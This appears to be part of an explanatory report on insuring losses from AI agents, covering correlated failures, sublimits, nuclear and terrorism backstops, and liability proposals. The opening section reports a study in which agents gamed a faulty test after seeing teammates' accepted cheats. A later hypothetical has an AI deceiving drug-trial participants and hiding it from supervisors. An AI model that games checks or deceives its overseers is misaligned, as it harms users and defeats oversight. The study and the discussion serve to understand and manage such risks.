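### Cheating that spreads between agents

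Correlation can also develop after agents start work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It was told not to write code to get around the test, but it could report the fault. In some experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work.

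Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing in the record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw one of these cheats in the record went on to cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

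An invoice firm could have the same problem if its agents shared a record of how they had handled difficult invoices. If one agent invented an order number and the firm's software accepted it, agents for other clients might do the same. Insurers usually assume that one client's losses are largely unrelated to another's, and that assumption would then be wrong. The firm could reduce the risk by giving each client's agent a separate record and checking work more carefully before the software accepts it.

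These results are not a reliable forecast of insurance losses. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiments don't show cheating spreading between companies that keep their records separate, so they give more reason to worry about many losses at one operator than about losses across the market.

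### What limits the damage

Two operators that rent the same model may give it very different powers. Suppose a faulty update makes the model accept forged bank details at 500 firms, but three-quarters of them have a phone check or payment cap that prevents a large loss. Only 125 firms would each have a $1 million claim. In the earlier example, this would reduce the premium from $59,000 to about $19,000. The insurer can't repair the model, but it can require these safeguards in its policies.

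But the checks have to be independent of the model. If the same model decides whether a phone call is necessary, it could make the payment and skip the call for the same reason. Even ordinary software may be less independent than it looks if AI wrote it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that programs by different models frequently fail on the same inputs, especially difficult ones. Some pairs of models were much less alike, so an operator could choose a different model to write the safeguards.

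Trout and colleagues point to two further protections on the provider side: each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider ready. Trout and colleagues give no figures for how many companies do this. A backup is very useful during an outage, when everyone can see that the main model has stopped. It is much less useful when the model is making bad payments that nobody has noticed, because the operator doesn't know to switch. The backup provider may also struggle if thousands of operators switch to it at once.

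Providers can fix models quickly, which also limits losses. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread between agents or work against many models, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has lasted or caused a major loss. Claims are therefore less likely to build up for decades, as they did with asbestos. But frequent updates give providers more chances to introduce faults, so speed helps only if they test changes well and can reverse them.

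In July 2024, a faulty update from the computer security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the outage cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars, which gives a sense of how much a failure in a widely used AI model might cost. Not all of that loss was insured, and a provider could reverse a bad model update for all its customers more easily than technicians can repair crashed computers. But a faulty agent could also cause losses that a crashed computer can't, such as by sending money to a fraudster.

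Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. An event like the CrowdStrike outage would therefore strain the private market but not necessarily overwhelm it. But insurers could use up this capacity quickly, since a thousand policies at AIUC's maximum limit of $50 million would add up to $50 billion in cover.

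### The tools insurers have

Insurers now control accumulation risk mainly with low limits and exclusions. A lower limit on every claim protects the insurer but doesn't make cover better value. If the insurer in the example halved each limit to $500,000, the premium would also halve, so operators would pay the same for each dollar of cover.

A separate, lower limit on losses from a shared fault, which insurers call a sublimit, is more effective. The table applies a sublimit to the 1,000 operators.

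| Policy | Cost of a 1-in-200 year | Premium per operator | Payment to an operator hit by the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | $500 million | $59,000 | $1 million |
| $100,000 sublimit | $55 million | $10,500 | $100,000 |
| Shared fault excluded | $12 million | $5,700 | Nothing |

All three policies pay up to $1 million for an independent mistake. The sublimit would be the best choice for many operators because it costs far less than full cover and still pays something after a shared fault. However, it would leave each affected operator with a $900,000 loss, and many could not afford to compensate their clients.

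Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from failures at model providers, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations that originate in the model. Excluding hallucinations could remove much of the cover an operator wants, since a language model's mistakes often originate in the model. If the invoice agent invents an account number, the operator would expect its AI insurance to pay, whether or not the same thing happened to anyone else.

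Proving where a mistake began can also be very hard. An adjuster might have to run the same request on the provider's model without the operator's software, examine any data the operator used to train the model further, and check the instructions and documents the agent received. The model may give a different answer the second time, or the provider may have replaced it. Without complete logs, the operator and insurer could spend more on experts than the $60,000 the bakery lost.

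An insurer could avoid much of this dispute if it defined a shared fault by the number of companies affected. For example, the sublimit might apply when a provider confirms a fault and at least 50 policyholders report losses from it within a month. Counting claims is easier than finding the cause of each one. But the invoice firm's cover would then depend on other policyholders' losses, and the firm might have to wait a month to learn how much the insurer would pay.

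The contract also has to define when many claims count as one event. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay whatever a single event costs above $50 million, and one faulty update leads to 500 claims of $1 million each. If the claims count as one event, the reinsurer pays $450 million. If they count as 500 events, it pays nothing, and the insurer may go bankrupt. Insurers fought over whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what links AI losses, such as whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

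An insurer needs to know which providers, cloud services and tools its policyholders share before it can set sensible limits. Nobody tracks this systematically across the market, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to record what each agent depends on. An insurer could then decline new customers whose provider already serves too many of its policyholders. But if three providers serve over 80% of the market, insurers can't all keep each provider below a fifth of their policies.

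A list of providers would also miss similar weaknesses in different models. An insurer that already tests applicants' agents with forged invoices could send them all the same set and record which agents fail on the same invoices. This would measure its exposure to a new fraud more directly, though it would have to repeat the tests as models changed.

Regular reports can help an insurer catch a problem before it becomes a catastrophe. Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re's aiSure requires continuing reports, so the insurer can spot several systems getting worse at once. It could then warn its other customers. Reporting is less useful against a fault that does all its damage within hours.

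### Which losses private insurers can cover

Ordinary mistakes are insurable even if most agents run on the same few models. If invoice agents pay a small, steady share of bills twice, an insurer can pool the losses much as it would pool losses from bookkeepers' mistakes. The main difficulty is estimating the error rate, because an insurer that underestimates it for one popular model will charge too little to everyone who uses that model.

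Outages at a large provider also look insurable with moderate limits. Operators notice them immediately, can switch to a backup or pay urgent bills by hand, and usually lose time before they lose much money. Cyber insurers have modelled similar failures of cloud services for years. Long outages would be harder to cover if companies no longer had employees who could do the agents' work.

Fraud that exploits a weakness shared by many agents is insurable when operators have independent controls on payments. Without those controls, one successful forgery could produce hundreds of large claims before anyone responds, so an insurer should offer only a small sublimit.

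A hidden fault in a widely used model is the hardest of these to insure. Backups don't help until someone notices the fault, and safeguards may depend on the same model. A specialist insurer that held capital for this risk alone might have to charge more than most operators could pay. It could offer much higher limits if reinsurers pooled the risk with unrelated catastrophes, but the reinsurers would first need to know how much AI risk they already carry through other policies.

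Insurers can treat misconduct that spreads among one operator's agents as a single loss with a single limit. They have almost nothing to base a price on for misconduct that spreads between operators, and nobody has yet shown that it would cause large claims.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is still low or can be managed through exclusions, because most agents do narrow jobs and few insurers have sold many AI policies. They expect this to change quickly as companies depend more on agents. Better safeguards and policy wording would not be enough for losses above about $50 billion, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, because private insurers don't have the capital to pay them.

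## Who should pay for losses too large for private insurers?

Suppose a faulty update to a popular model lets fraudsters empty the accounts of hundreds of thousands of businesses, at a cost of $100 billion. Based on Trout and colleagues' estimate, private insurers might cover at most $50 billion of that. The rest would fall on the victims, the companies that build the models or the taxpayer. Governments have already had to divide up losses that private insurers would not cover, such as those from nuclear accidents and terrorism.

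### Nuclear power's layers of cover

In the 1950s, private insurers declined to cover commercial reactors on their own, and power companies wanted a cap on their liability for an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a cap and specified in advance who would pay up to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums for an accident at one reactor.

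| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's own liability insurance |
| From there to about $15.5 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares of up to $158 million per reactor |
| From there to about $16.3 billion | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything more | Nobody, unless Congress approves the money |

After a $5 billion accident, the site's insurance would pay $500 million and reactor owners would share the rest, at about $47 million per reactor. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims would wait about two years for the last of the money. If the owners owed their maximum shares, victims would wait more than six years.

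The site's own insurance costs only about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.2% of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In return for the limit, owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims can get money quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million.

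No American nuclear accident has cost more than the site's own insurance, so the shared layer is untested. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because it would involve three reactors and each counts separately. Victims would depend on Congress for the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it spares reactor owners part of the cost of the worst accidents.

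### How reactor owners check each other

The shared layer does little by itself to punish carelessness. After that $5 billion accident, the owner who caused it would pay the same $47 million per reactor as the most careful owner. But sharing the losses gives every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, owners also feared that one more accident would close all their plants, and the head of Detroit Edison called each licence holder "a hostage of every other licensee".

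In December 1979 the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, describe how it works. Inspectors assess a plant's staff, equipment, procedures and managers. INPO then grades the plants and shows the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. The best plants get a plaque, and executives from the worst have to discuss their problems in front of their peers. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". INPO used to send its written reports to the whole industry, but executives worried about the risks of frank criticism and the inspectors softened what they wrote. Now only the plant's owner receives the report.

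INPO can put heavy pressure on managers who ignore it, even though it cannot close a plant. Its evaluations repeatedly found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It then formed a panel of industry experts, whose harsh findings led the board to push the company's top managers into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant improved.

Insurance strengthens INPO's position. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL's members must belong to INPO, so an owner that left INPO would risk losing its required insurance.

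NEIL also has its own engineers, who help members prevent losses. It can return money to members, or stop doing so when it needs the capital. According to the rating agency AM Best, it could demand up to ten times a member's annual premium after heavy losses, though it never has. Members need a good credit rating or collateral to show that they could pay.

The industry's record did improve. Taylor and Wolak cite a study which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island, most of all at the plants with the worst records. This would be expected if inspectors concentrated on those plants, although bad records also tend to improve by chance. In the same period, the government changed its oversight, bigger companies took over many plants, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement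 came from INPO, and it offers even less evidence about NEIL.

The absence of another major accident in 47 years is weaker evidence than it seems, because by the rule of three it only rules out a rate above about one every 15 years. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, considers INPO far more effective than the government's regulator, but objects that the big utilities control it and have little reason to welcome newcomers.

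### Terrorism and the free backstop

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism without pricing it properly. After the attacks, they rushed to exclude it. Many bank loans required this cover. Trout and colleagues report that its loss grounded commercial aircraft and halted major construction projects. They put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Destroyed property accounted for only $42 billion, and much of the rest resulted from fear among consumers and businesses.

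Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, the government pays part of insurers' losses above a deductible. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this coverage. Insurers did return to the market, but Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

When the government covers the largest losses for free, companies have less reason to prevent them, because whoever pays for a precaution gets only part of the savings. Suppose a model provider could spend $50 million a year on safeguards that cut the annual chance of a $10 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would prevent an average of $100 million in losses a year. If an insurer covers the first $1 billion and the government covers the rest for free, the insurer saves only $10 million a year, which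 is too little to fund a discount that covers the cost of the safeguards. If the government charged a fee based on the risk, it could cut that fee by $90 million a year, and the provider would buy the safeguards.

Moral hazard is probably a bigger problem for AI than for terrorism. The owner of an office tower can do little to make an attack less likely, whereas a model provider can test its model for longer, restrict it or not release it.

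### A mutual, bonds or the taxpayer

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI companies form a mutual insurer like the nuclear power industry's Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Members would pay premiums, set safety rules and inspect one another with help from ordinary insurers. Each would have a reason to be strict because it would help pay for the others' disasters.

However, reactor owners had advantages that AI companies lack. A loss can be spread across 95 reactors, but a $20 billion loss split among five AI companies would cost each $4 billion. A disaster might also frighten investors away from the industry just as the mutual asked its members for money. Taylor and Wolak point out that government agencies regulated reactor owners' revenues, so the owners had little to gain from taking risks. An AI company may gain a great deal by releasing a powerful model before its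 rivals. It would also have to show its most valuable secrets to inspectors those rivals pay for.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors, who might put $1 billion into a safe account and receive interest plus a premium from the insurer. If a defined catastrophe happened, the insurer would use the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors would get it back. Victims wouldn't have to worry about the payer going bankrupt, but locking up the whole sum makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

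Some researchers hope that the price of such bonds would show how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because investors know much less than the developers do. Someone would still have to inspect the company before investors could price the bond. The company would have a reason to improve only if it paid the premium, directly or through its insurer, and a better inspection result lowered that premium.

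In the CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen proposes a federal backstop with the same layers as the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. If the industry fund held $25 billion, taxpayers would pay $74.5 billion of a $100 billion loss.

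Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because setting sensible limits requires knowing what AI failures cost. The law would also have to define which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. After the NotPetya malware hit the drug company Merck in 2017, Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, with about $1.4 billion at stake. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

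The promise of a backstop creates moral hazard even in years without a disaster. Allen overlooks this in arguing that the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers manage without it, because it will never pay out. The first two layers would leave companies with some money at risk, but in the $100 billion example they would cover only about a quarter of the loss.

Allen recommends that private verifiers with a government licence carry out inspections. Connecticut has passed a law to license up to five of them in a pilot from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's paper. A licence can bar verifiers from owning shares in the companies they check, as the Connecticut and Ohio plans would, but it doesn't by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient verifier.

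The government could also charge developers for its promise to cover these losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory fee each time a company trains a powerful model. The fee would depend on the risk, unlike the federal fee that reactor owners once paid, which was based on their plants' maximum power and gave them no reason to run a plant more safely. A survey of experts would estimate the risk. Each expert would also predict the others' answers, and experts would be paid more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. A developer's answers would not count towards its own fee.

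Some of the fees would go to safety research, with the largest subsidies for projects that several companies support. If companies contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project would receive

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)².

If one company gave a project $1 million, the government would add nothing, but if four companies each gave $250,000, the government would add $3 million, for a total of $4 million. Trout acknowledges that both the survey and the funding formula need more testing. Even honest experts could be badly wrong about an event that has never happened. Still, a fee that rises with the estimated risk, even if imperfect, would give companies more reason to be careful than a free government promise to cover losses.

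### Insurance needs someone to sue

All of these schemes depend on liability law. If nobody can sue a company for a catastrophe, the company has no reason to insure against such claims or help pay claims against a rival.

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would protect leading AI developers from civil liability when people use their models to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI backed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) also sets requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, but publishing a protocol would cost developers much less than paying for a disaster.

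Other proposals would make lawsuits easier. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law could help the flour supplier, who has no contract with the invoice firm or its model provider. Senate negotiators are considering a duty to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland expects this to lead to conflict over who pays (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

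### Charging for near-catastrophes

Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make companies pay when a smaller failure suggests that a catastrophe could easily have happened. Imagine that an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was

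0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The company would owe this sum as punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Each participant would receive another $20 million. A large company could pay $2 billion, but no company could pay $1 trillion after the catastrophe.

The award depends on the jury's estimate of a risk that nobody can measure well. If the jury had put the chance at 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but an insurer would still have to predict what different juries will estimate.

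American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards that are many times the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures or state courts could change these rules. Trout doubts that the threat of punitive damages would make companies more careful, and suspects that some would consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

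The most worrying objection is that companies might prevent the near-misses without preventing the catastrophe. A developer could train its model to behave well in drug trials without fixing its deeper faults. Weil acknowledges this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would make the award depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm also makes the catastrophe less likely. Juries would then have to estimate a second number that is even harder to estimate than the first.

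### Strict, exclusive and capped liability

Trout would borrow nuclear law's approach for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The company that developed the model would have to pay even if it had been careful. Victims could sue only that company, and the law would limit the total it had to pay.

Part of the argument for a single defendant is that it avoids duplicate insurance. If victims could sue the model provider, the operator and everyone else involved, each would need cover for the same disaster, and insurers would have to hold capital for all those policies. A limit on liability keeps the premium affordable. If the limit is well above what the company owns and the law requires insurance up to it, the company still pays for more of the risk than it otherwise would. Trout suggests that a limit far above $200 billion would mostly reduce AI development without making it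 more careful.

Weil objects that the nuclear bargain suits an industry whose engineers know how to build safe plants. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This is a good argument against a low limit on liability, but a weaker one against a limit higher than any company or insurer could pay.

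Making one company liable for everything can also make other companies less careful. Suppose the invoice firm removes its payment cap to please a large client, and a model fault then empties the client's account as part of a much larger disaster. The client could sue only the model provider. Trout and colleagues note that the provider could usually seek repayment from others, but it would have to know what the invoice firm had done. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, proposes instead letting victims recover their full losses from any leading developer in the chain, which would then split the cost with the others. Its model law would also bar a developer from arguing that the AI "acted on its own".

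Either way, courts would need to know which events the special rules cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. Deciding whether a bad payment "easily could have" been a catastrophe is much harder than identifying a radiation leak.

### Should the law require cover?

The usual case for compulsory insurance is that companies without enough assets to pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy it voluntarily. Trout adds that the AI companies most likely to succeed may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they take risks that others avoid. A compulsory premium would make these companies account for an insurer's estimate of the danger as well as their own. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover. They could also share the cost of safety research through the pool, which would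 keep competitors from copying it for free.

Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous abilities grow. A developer could release the model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided the money. But insurers sell very little of this cover. Allen reports that OpenAI can buy only about $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A law that required $10 billion of cover now would probably act as a ban. Model providers would need a mutual or a priced backstop before such a law took effect.

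Modest requirements for operators are more practical. For example, California's vehicle code requires companies to have $5 million of insurance, a surety bond or proof that they can insure themselves before they test self-driving cars on public roads. This ensures that someone can pay for a serious crash. But the amount doesn't increase with the number of cars, even though one software fault could affect the whole fleet.

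Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also makes it easier for victims to collect. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. An insurer can refuse to compensate an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or knowingly failed to install an essential safety update.

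Under a similar rule, the invoice firm's insurer would pay the bakery the $60,000 and then argue with the model provider about who was at fault. An insurer with hundreds of such claims would have far better evidence than one bakery and much more reason to sue, so it would put pressure on the provider that a small operator could not. The insurer would still have to prove its case, and the provider's contract with the operator might block the claim. It is also harder to prove that an agent made the wrong payment than that a car was driving itself, so the law would have to require complete logs.

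American lawmakers have so far focused more on lawsuits and audits than on compulsory AI insurance. A House bill from September 2026 would require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could make insurance easier to sell if insurers were allowed to read the results.

### Losses that no fund can repay

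Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone, about 600 times the Price-Anderson limit for one reactor. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic of that size, the government could borrow to compensate some of the victims, but no mutual or bond market could pay for a meaningful share of the damage.

Insurance against a catastrophe that destroys the insurers, the courts and the state would be worthless at any coverage limit, because nobody could compensate for the loss. Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is to humanity's existence.

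Payments can influence companies only if they are due before the catastrophe, while there is still someone to collect them. Trout's training fee and Weil's awards for near-misses would both meet this condition. But a company that expected enormous profits might pay the fee and go ahead, so a government that considers the risk unacceptable at any price would have to forbid the activity.
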